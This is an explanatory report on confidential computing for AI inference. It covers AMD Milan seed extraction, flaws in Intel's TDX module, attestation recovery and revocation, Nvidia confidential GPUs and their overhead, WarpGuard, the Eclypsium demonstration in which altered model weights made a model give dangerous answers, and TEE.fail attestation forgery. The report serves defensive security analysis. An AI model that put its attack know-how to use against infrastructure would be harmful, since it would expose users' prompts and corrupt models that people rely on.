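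AMD's bulletin of 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), likewise calls MilanLaunchy "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021". It covers the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded version and the Threadripper PRO chips, and does not mention the extraction of the root seed.

AMD's reasoning depends on its 2021 fix, in which the company stopped distributing the vulnerable kind of firmware and raised the bootloader's security version. An operator could still reinstall old firmware, because nobody can change the chip's permanent code and Milan has no mechanism to refuse an old bootloader. But the operator would then obtain only the old version's key, which a careful relying party rejects. Shen and Qin agree that this fix was effective against the first weakness alone.

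It does not work once the attacker can reach the root seed. An operator could start the machine from old firmware, extract the seed, and sign reports for the newest version from then on. AMD is right that MilanLaunchy doesn't work on modern firmware, but the operator chooses which firmware to install, and customers were supposed to be able to check that choice using the version in the report. Shen and Qin have also published working code, so another attacker would not have to repeat their research.

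For future chips, the researchers recommend hardware protection against changes to the seed. They also suggest deriving the key from a measurement of the firmware instead of its version number, so altered firmware would produce a different key. But then new firmware could no longer compute the keys of older versions, and AMD could not issue several releases under one security version.

### Google's review of Intel's TDX module

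Intel does much of the equivalent work in the TDX module, a program that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. The hypervisor has to go through the module to create these machines, give them memory or move them. A flaw in the module may give the hypervisor access that TDX should deny it.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of version 1.5 of the module that Google carried out with Intel's help over five months in 2025. The reviewers concentrated on two new features. Partitioning allows virtual machines to run inside a protected virtual machine. Live migration lets an operator move a protected machine to another server while it runs, for example to repair the first server. Version 1.5 had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0.

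Migration is hard to secure because the untrusted hypervisor has to carry the data. The module on the first server encrypts the machine's memory and state into bundles that the hypervisor can't read. A helper virtual machine on each server checks the other side's module against a policy and passes on the encryption keys. The second server's module then rebuilds the protected machine from the bundles. Migration therefore gives the module a second way to create a protected machine, with different steps and checks, and the hypervisor can interrupt some of those steps and resume them later.

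The engineers read the code by hand and wrote a Python toolkit to run experiments on a real TDX server, which they had lacked for their previous review in 2023. Conventional automated code analysis found little. The team also used two Google AI tools, Gemini to analyse the code and NotebookLM to navigate the long specifications. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Intel's account in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). In their summaries of the results, neither company credits the AI tools with finding particular vulnerabilities, so it is hard to judge how much the tools contributed.

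Google found five vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX module. One let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine, so a dishonest operator could have read and altered everything in it. The other four could leak the module's own confidential memory. Google also reported 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. It found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its confidential computing customers, and Intel had fixed all five by the time the two companies published the results on 10 February 2026.

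The review did not cover everything TDX depends on. It excluded the component that signs attestations and attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory access. The helper program for migration was not ready for review, and the team did not have access to the source code for MCHECK, which checks the processor's configuration. Microsoft had also reviewed version 1.5 with Intel and found several vulnerabilities. In August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed further high-severity flaws in the module. Repeated reviews make the module safer, but there is little reason to think they have found every serious bug.

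### TCB recovery

A fix protects customers only if they can tell which machines have it. Intel calls its procedure for this *TCB recovery*, after the trusted computing base. The module and other trusted components each have a security version number, which the machine includes in its attestation. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it raises the affected component's number and publishes new signed reference data. The operator installs the update, in some cases without restarting the server. A verifier then compares the numbers in the attestation with Intel's data to see whether the machine is up to date.

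This works for the flaws Google found because the quoting enclave, a component separate from the module, holds the key that signs attestations. Even if the hypervisor exploits an old module to take over a protected machine, that does not let it sign an attestation for the new module.

According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier could request the new reference data for these fixes from 10 February 2026 by choosing the "early" setting. Intel will not make that data the default until 10 February 2027. A relying party that keeps the default and adds no stricter rule can therefore go on accepting a module with publicly known flaws for a year. Intel justifies such grace periods by the disruption an immediate change would cause, since a large share of a service's users might be on machines not yet updated.

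A grace period makes sense when operators are honest but slow. It is much less suitable for an AI service that uses TDX to protect prompts from its operator, because the operator decides when to install the fix. A dishonest operator could keep the old module for the whole year and still pass a default check. Such a service should use the early data and accept that some machines will be unavailable until their operators update them.

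The checking process can fail too. Intel's forum moderator Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that a fault in Intel's reference data in 2025 made verifiers require a larger update than some machines needed. Intel (2026) reported in August that its library for checking attestations could return too little detail for customers to verify a machine's security.

AMD can repair some flaws in a similar way. After researchers found that its processors accepted improperly signed microcode, AMD issued an update and let confidential virtual machines confirm through their attestation reports that the server had installed it. That confirmation can't be trusted on a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked.

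Suppose an operator has updated 950 of its 1,000 servers. If the flaw is like those in the TDX module, a relying party can require the new version and exclude the other 50. But if the operator has the root seeds of those 50, all 1,000 servers can present a valid signature for the new version. The relying party must then reject all of them or take the operator's word for which ones are safe.

### Revoking a chip

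When a key leaks, the issuer usually revokes its certificate, announcing that nobody should accept it any longer. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line, and Asad and colleagues advise every verifier to check it.

The revocation list is poorly suited to a leak from a single chip, because standard lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for the affected chip, but existing ones remain valid for seven years. It could also publish a separate list of chip identity numbers, but verifiers would need new software to use it.

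AMD could instead revoke the intermediate certificate that vouches for all Milan chips. That would stop the forgeries, but it would also end attestation for every Milan owner, including those who never misused a chip. Issuing new certificates wouldn't solve the problem, because AMD can't tell which seeds someone has extracted, and the rest could still be extracted later. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative key that hides the individual chip's identity, but this doesn't help either, because AMD delivers it to the machine under the protection of the versioned key.

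After revocation, a Milan processor would still work for ordinary computing, but its owner could no longer use it to sell computing that customers can verify is confidential. If an operator had 2,000 such servers and replacements cost $10,000 each, for example, it would have to spend $20 million or give up that business. It could recover part of the cost by using the old servers for other work. The prospect of such losses gives a chip maker a strong reason to avoid revocation, and AMD's bulletin does not announce a revocation.

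A relying party can refuse reports from Milan chips and accept those from later generations without waiting for AMD. A forger with only a Milan seed cannot get around this rule, because AMD certifies Milan under a separate root key. Operators with no newer chips bear the loss, but refusal seems the only safe policy for an AI service that promises protection from its own operator.

### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

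Shen and Qin obtained a secret that the hardware should have protected, without breaking any cryptographic algorithm. If the algorithm itself failed, an attacker could forge signatures without touching the chip, even if the seed were perfectly protected.

AMD's chain uses RSA signatures to protect the firmware and AMD's certificates, and ECDSA signatures to protect the attestation reports.

| Signature | Algorithm | What a forger could do | How AMD could probably replace it |
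|---|---|---|---|
| On the secure processor's firmware | RSA | Run altered firmware | New chips |
| On AMD's certificates | RSA, 4,096-bit keys | Certify a chip that does not exist | New root key and certificates, and updated verifiers |
| On attestation reports | ECDSA, curve P-384 | Invent a machine's measurements | New firmware, if the chip can run the new algorithm |

The firmware signature is the hardest to replace because the chip's permanent code checks it, using a stored hash of AMD's public key. AMD could write firmware that uses a better algorithm for everything else, but the chip would still use the old algorithm to check whether that firmware was genuine. An attacker who could forge a signature under the old algorithm could install different firmware.

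The question became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so more careful programming would not remove them. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and have restricted access to the findings.

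They named no algorithms, so it is unknown how the findings affect attestation, if at all. They did say that the findings do not weaken the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. RSA and ECDSA are not among those standards, but neither are many other widely used algorithms. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

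Chips will take longer. AMD's root certificates last 25 years, and a chip certificate issued in December 2026 is valid until December 2033. If RSA or ECDSA turns out to be affected, a relying party would have to stop accepting these certificates well before they expire, which would affect owners in the same way as revocation.

A weakness in signatures would mainly endanger future requests, since an attestation forged in 2028 cannot expose a prompt sent safely in 2026. But an operator who records encrypted prompts now could read them later if the method used to agree on the encryption keys proves weak. Services can usually replace that method with a software update, long before anyone replaces the chips.

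## Nvidia's confidential GPUs: extending the chain to the AI chip

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's data only while it stays in the main processor and its memory. A large AI model does most of its calculations on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip, often made by Nvidia, with its own memory. Data travels between the two chips over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, where the operator can read or alter it.

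A confidential virtual machine can use an untrusted disk or network card because it encrypts the data first, and the device only has to store or carry it. But a GPU has to calculate with the data, so the prompt and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers) must sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change that memory, so an operator who couldn't read a prompt inside the confidential virtual machine could read it once it reached the GPU.

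Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode seals off a region of the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor. It works only alongside TDX, SEV-SNP or a similar technology, because the driver (the software that controls the GPU) runs inside the confidential virtual machine and sets up the mode from there. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine also gains control of the GPU, so the flaws in AMD's Milan chips and Intel's TDX module also put the GPU at risk.

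### From power-on to the first prompt

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how an H100 starts in confidential mode. Several small processors inside the GPU take part in its secure boot. The first to start is the Foundation Security Processor, whose permanent code checks its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks that firmware. The driver then sends the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on the first part of this firmware, and that part checks the remainder.

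The driver and the GPU System Processor also establish a shared secret using an industry protocol called SPDM. They derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different directions and kinds of traffic. For bulk data, a counter changes with each encrypted message, so the operator can't record a message and resend it later. The GPU also blocks most host access to its control registers and all host access to the protected memory.

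Software in the confidential virtual machine then starts attestation by sending the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. Each GPU has a unique identity key in its fuses. Each time it starts, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs the report, as Shen and Qin recommended for AMD's future chips.

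The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. Someone could have tampered with the driver, which supplies some of the certificates, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root. It also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Because every GPU has its own identity certificate, Nvidia should be able to revoke a single chip, which AMD's certificates make difficult. The verifier then downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver versions and compares them with the report.

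Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and offers a cloud service that does the whole check. The check therefore could not reveal a backdoor that Nvidia itself had built in, such as the one Chinese authorities suspected in its H20 chip.

If the measurements match, the confidential virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. The owner of the data or the model should release secrets only after this. The owner can leave the decryption keys with a key broker, a service that checks the attestation before handing them over. In Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues' *ENCLAVEX* (2026), the broker checks the virtual machine, the GPU and finally the AI application, and gives the keys only to the application. It checks the application because an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open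 a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user.

### Tying the two reports together

The processor and the GPU sign separate reports, and a customer needs to know that both describe the same system. The security firm CENSUS tried to verify this on Google's cloud with TDX and an H100. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), Intel's service for checking both reports together did not work there, so the testers linked them by hand. The virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash into the processor's signed report. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection that used the same certificate, which tied the attestation to the virtual machine the client had just checked.

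This link depends on the processor's report being genuine. TEE.fail showed that an operator who can forge that report can use a GPU attestation from another machine.

The link also depends on the driver. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the session keys and defeat the encryption between the chips, while the GPU's report still looked correct. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, for example by measuring the file system that holds it. A customer who checks only the GPU's report learns that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not who controls it.

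### What outsiders could reconstruct

Nvidia has published the source code of some of its drivers but not the GPU's firmware or much of the software that AI programs use. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University added their own monitoring code to the open drivers and intercepted calls from the closed ones. By comparing the results with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts, they worked out the start-up sequence, the list of keys and six paths by which data moves between the processor and the GPU.

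| Path | Findings of Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The host can't read the contents but can read the headers, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time taken can reveal the size of larger transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | The host can see when an error occurs, which is a low risk |
| Memory shared by processor and GPU | Some queue data is unprotected, though signature checks may prevent misuse |
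| Erasure of memory after use | The host can watch the process and tamper with the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

These weaknesses mostly expose information about what the GPU is doing, and some might let a host disrupt it. Gu and colleagues did not show a way to read prompts or weights. They reported the findings to Nvidia and recommended that it encrypt the headers and hide the timing differences.

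Researchers could not determine which of the GPU's processors switches on confidential mode, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different ones. They also scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode and found that about 99.8% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether it is safe to leave these fields readable.

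The largest gap is in the CUDA path, because it carries users' data, the model's weights and the programs that run the model. Gu's team saw the CUDA software collect its encryption keys but couldn't see how it used them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, later copied 8.25 gibibytes of data out of a newer GPU and found that calls to the decryption software covered 8.44 gibibytes. The bulk data therefore does seem to be encrypted, though the test doesn't rule out leaks elsewhere.

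### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential mode on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each test with and without TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode, keeping everything else the same. Both work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests it would benefit from a low overhead figure, but they also report the configurations that performed badly.

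| Model | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 | 2–3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 8 | 32 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 4 | 32 | 1.5% |

The delay users notice varied just as much. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on standard software, the average wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. For Nemotron at the same load, both delays rose by only about 2%.

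Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. The slowdown comes from communication, including the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at a time, each step produced the next token for all eight and took about 185 commands, which should add 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. The added delay stays about the same when the server handles more requests at once, so it makes up a smaller share of each step.

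Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and submitting it as one. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

A second slowdown occurs when the GPU sends each new token back to the main processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the copy is still under way, but in confidential mode the next token has to wait until the copy finishes. This accounts for most of the loss with Qwen3-8B. Nemotron's design never allows the two steps to overlap, so this change had little effect on it. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes the wait, but the usual versions of the serving software did not yet include it. An operator who switches on confidential mode without the patch may therefore see throughput losses nearer 35% than 3%. Serving the same traffic requires about 3% more GPUs after a 3% loss and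 64% more after a 39% loss.

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Encryption reduced the connection's speed by 11 to 18% in direct transfers. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for operations that combine results from all the GPUs, but the speeds they list for the most common one fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is a 16% loss. Software can't remove this slowdown, but it can reduce the traffic between GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

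The performance loss also depends on the length of the reply. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,048. Training, in which the GPUs exchange data constantly, took 11 to 13% longer, and 24% longer with lower-precision numbers.

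Much of the apparent improvement from Hopper to Blackwell may come from software. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, a later Hopper chip. The 35% figure is close to what Asad and Grunseid found on Blackwell with a model of the same size and unpatched software.

### Protection across many GPUs

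The largest models need more than one GPU. Accounts of how far the protection extends differ mainly because they describe different GPU generations. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could give a confidential virtual machine only one. CENSUS found in April 2025 that Nvidia had not yet enabled protected transfers between H100s. Cybersecurity News reports that Nvidia has a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight H100s or H200s, and that this mode also needs TDX or SEV-SNP on the main processor.

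On Blackwell, one confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a server, and the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them. The protected connection ends at the edge of the server that Asad and Grunseid tested. Large AI clusters usually let a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data moving between GPUs in different servers must instead pass through each server's main processor. The virtual machines at both ends can encrypt the data before it crosses the network, so several servers can still work together confidentially, but more slowly. The slowdown, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, particularly affects services that read prompts on one group of servers and write replies on another.

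A newer standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU and a network card directly into its protected area. That could restore the fast route, but the tested system did not support TDISP.

### Checking a program while it runs

A GPU's attestation covers the firmware the GPU loaded but not what happens afterwards, which is the same limit measured boot has. Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit a memory bug in a GPU program to make it jump to code of the attacker's choice. The attack doesn't change the program's file, so a check at loading time would not detect it.

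Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, try to detect this while the program runs. Most of them work at Nvidia. Before the program is deployed, WarpGuard maps every jump the program's code permits. As the program runs, added code records its path, and a separate verifier compares that path with the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record individually. But it runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally follow the same path. WarpGuard therefore keeps one record per warp, or one for each branch if the warp splits.

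WarpGuard also records which program the main processor sends to the GPU, from which point in its own code, and with what settings. This could catch an attacker who swaps one approved program for another, which a hash check would miss because both programs would pass. For example, an attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with a genuine model for a different task that nearly always reports a clear path.

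The team tested only one attack, a reproduction of Guo's, and WarpGuard flagged the forbidden jump. The prototype doesn't check the main processor's path, and a person has to inspect the record of launched programs.

WarpGuard slows AI models far more than confidential mode does. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested eight image-processing models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. Recording only the start of each function made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording every block of code made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so tracing hardware inside the GPU could reduce it considerably. At present WarpGuard looks usable for some robots but not for a large chatbot. It also can't yet handle GPU code that AI software generates as it runs, and it assumes that the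 operating system and drivers haven't been compromised.

WarpGuard checks the path a program takes through its code but doesn't check the data. An attacker who changes a model's weights in memory changes its answers but not that path, so WarpGuard would probably not detect the attack.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on a model's weights. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as joint work with Nvidia. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely altered the weights so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another case, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users could not notice it. Eclypsium used Nvidia's platform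 but said the problem also affects other hardware.

The attacker first needs control of hardware or software beneath the model. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Other targets are the firmware and the management processors, such as the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets staff run a server remotely. Nvidia warns that these controllers are often not covered by normal security monitoring, and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

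Eclypsium sells products that protect against this kind of attack by monitoring the firmware of servers, including those that run AI. It had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups ten months earlier (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it announced a new security platform in response. According to 何, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, which gives them more weight than the companies' word alone.

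Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Confidential mode should be one of those protections, because it keeps the host's software, firmware and management controller out of the GPU's protected memory. It was not reported whether confidential mode was switched on during the demonstration, so the demonstration is not evidence that anyone has broken it. Confidential mode also would not stop an attacker already inside the confidential virtual machine, where the driver and the serving software have permission to change the weights.

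## TEE.fail: what an operator with physical access can do, and how operators could be vouched for

Nvidia's confidential mode depends on TDX or SEV-SNP in the main processor. All three defend against an operator who attacks through software, but an operator can also open the server. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) reports that the researchers built the equipment for under $1,000, using second-hand supplies. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, and some services that rely on TEEs had cited that expense as a reason not to worry about physical attacks.

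The attack works on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. The team demonstrated it on Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list.

### A forged report from any computer

Each Intel server has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign both SGX and TDX attestations. Chuang's team extracted this key from a machine with every security update and the best rating from Intel's checks, "UpToDate". They could then certify their own signing keys and produce a valid report containing any measurement on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes. One forged report received the top rating even though its measurements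 were nonsense.

TCB recovery, Intel's usual remedy, rejects machines that lack the latest fix, so it would not have excluded this one, which already had it. Intel could revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if it learned of the theft.

The team also tested the attack on AI software using Phala's dstack, which lets developers run applications inside TDX and attach an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. They forged the TDX report and presented it with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat program for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. A customer of such a service would have seen valid evidence for both chips and sent prompts to a machine whose operator could read everything.

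Better protection for Intel's own keys would not have been enough, because the attack can also extract keys from the software that the hardware is meant to protect. The team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in SGX enclaves, by taking a secret key directly from the protected memory of one of its machines. They used that key to obtain the master key for the whole network. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

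WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts their hardware cost at between $50 and $1,000. Many of the same researchers worked on WireTap and TEE.fail, while Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | What the researchers obtained |
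|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel's provisioning key for SGX and TDX, and keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

### The same data, the same ciphertext

Someone who reads the traffic to memory sees only ciphertext, but current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory *deterministically*. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

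Suppose a clinic's program stores each patient's test result in turn at the same memory address. The table shows made-up two-digit ciphertexts for four patients.

| Patient | Result | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | Negative | 19 | 83 |
| 3 | Negative | 19 | 07 |
| 4 | Positive | 52 | 61 |

An observer who knows that patient 1 tested positive can read the other three results from the deterministic column without the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from similar repetitions in encrypted data. In the last column, the processor also mixes in a counter that goes up with every write, so repeated data no longer produces repeated ciphertext.

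Intel once used such counters in the original SGX, which it designed for PCs, with one for each block of protected memory. To stop an attacker from putting back an old counter value, SGX arranged the counters in a tree. Each level protected the one below, and the top level stayed inside the processor.

This added more overhead as the protected memory grew. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that each extra level of the tree covered eight times as much memory, but the counters also took up memory, and the processor had to fetch several levels of them to check one piece of data. Developers had also begun to put whole applications into enclaves. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of encrypted memory to 1 terabyte, 2,048 times as much. Three more levels would have covered only 512 times as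 much, so the old design would have needed four more.

Intel dropped the tree from its server chips instead. Without that decision, running a large AI service in a confidential virtual machine would probably be impractical. Johnson and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, acknowledged in their comparison that the new design no longer detects altered or replayed memory if the attacker has physical access. It keeps data secret from someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not from someone who watches while the data changes. TEE.fail is an attack of the kind they had excluded from the design's protections.

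Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine, so an update can't restore the counters and the flaw will remain for the life of the chips.

Newer chips have partial defences. Intel (2025) recommends an optional mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, that checks memory for tampering. This helps against Battering RAM, which redirects memory accesses, but it would not hide repeated ciphertexts from a device that only reads them. AMD's Zen 5 chips can prevent the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but TEE.fail got around this by reading the ciphertext outside the processor.

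### The operator's two roles

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks, a limit both had published years before. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access by showing that these TEEs cannot withstand it.

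Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. Asad and colleagues point out that the security model distrusts whoever manages the hypervisor but trusts whoever physically hosts the server, although in today's clouds the company that runs the chip usually does both.

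Whether this makes sense depends on the attacker. The intruders that Dragos found at three AI providers worked remotely, so they couldn't have attached anything to a server's memory. A single dishonest administrator at a large cloud company would also struggle to do so. The Ritual author describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and thinks a hardware attack there would involve several people and be hard to hide. At such a company, different staff hold the two roles in practice.

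The distinction between administrators and technicians matters little if the company itself wants the data, because its managers can give orders to both. It matters even less at a small provider where one person has both the administrator's password and the key to the server room.

TEE.fail also exposes customers to operators they didn't choose. A stolen provisioning key can sign reports for any computer, so an app that accepts every up-to-date Intel server relies on everyone who owns one not tampering with the hardware. A provider could buy a single server, extract its key at home, and then run its whole service on unprotected machines. The customer couldn't tell from the reports, because a standard attestation identifies the chip and the software but not their location. The Ritual author points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can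 run it on their own TDX server, even "in my basement lab". The resulting attestation looks just like one from Google's data centre.

Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they trust their cloud. To follow this advice, users need evidence of who has the machine.

### A second root of trust in the data centre

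Cloud companies already sign some evidence of this kind. According to Flashbots, an organisation that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, Google certifies a *virtual TPM*, a program that does the job of a Trusted Platform Module, for each virtual machine. The certificate names the virtual machine and the customer's project. But nothing in the standard reports ties the virtual TPM, which Google vouches for, to the TDX report, which Intel vouches for. An operator could therefore present a TPM certificate from a rented Google machine alongside a TDX report from a machine in the basement.

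Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed a way to connect them, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Five of the six authors are affiliated with Flashbots, whose own BuilderNet system was among the targets of TEE.fail. DCEA uses two roots of trust. Intel certifies the processor, and the owner of the data centre certifies a hardware TPM in the same server. The protocol has four main steps:

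1. When the server starts, it records measurements of its firmware, its hypervisor and the virtual TPM program in the hardware TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that it can use only while the hardware TPM holds the approved measurements. The hardware TPM signs a statement linking this key to the server.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own Intel-signed report.
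4. The relying party sends a nonce and receives both the Intel report and the TPM evidence. It checks the two certificate chains, the nonce and the hash, and confirms that the measurements in both sets of evidence agree.

DCEA mainly addresses a relay attack, in which the operator runs the confidential virtual machine in a basement, where a physical attack is possible, and forwards every TPM request to a genuine machine in a guarded data centre, so every answer carries a valid signature. DCEA makes this fail in one of two ways. If the basement machine uses its own virtual TPM, the hash in its Intel report doesn't match the key that signed the data centre's evidence. If the operator changes the software on the data-centre machine to answer the basement machine's requests, the measurements change and the virtual TPM can no longer use its key.

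Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so a relying party would also need the data centre's certificate, which shows which server answered. Rezabek and colleagues list five other attacks, such as forging TPM evidence or running an altered virtual TPM, but treat them mostly as ways to prepare a relay. They also formally prove that, under their assumptions, a relying party will accept only evidence from a single machine.

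DCEA gives the strongest evidence on a *bare-metal* server, which a service rents whole and runs with its own hypervisor. The cloud company then runs the building and another company manages the software, so different companies hold the operator's two roles. In an ordinary cloud, one company runs the virtual TPM, issues its certificate and guards the server, so the evidence depends on that company's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues consider this reliance reasonable because a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more than it gained.

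They built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. Of the five cloud companies they compared, only Google offered everything they needed for both kinds of server. They estimate that the checks take about 0.6 seconds: 0.3 for the virtual TPM's signature, 0.05 for the TDX report on Google's cloud and 0.2 for the comparison. That estimate applies to an ordinary cloud machine. A hardware TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TDX report on a local bare-metal server took 1.1, so the stronger version could need nearly two seconds. A service can run the checks once per customer session, so the delay shouldn't matter much.

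Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Cloud companies would have to certify their TPMs for this purpose. The design doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers the protocol uses to record software after launch. The TPM's certificate can also reveal which region a service runs in, which some operators will want to keep private. To avoid this, the virtual machine could compare the evidence itself and send only the result.

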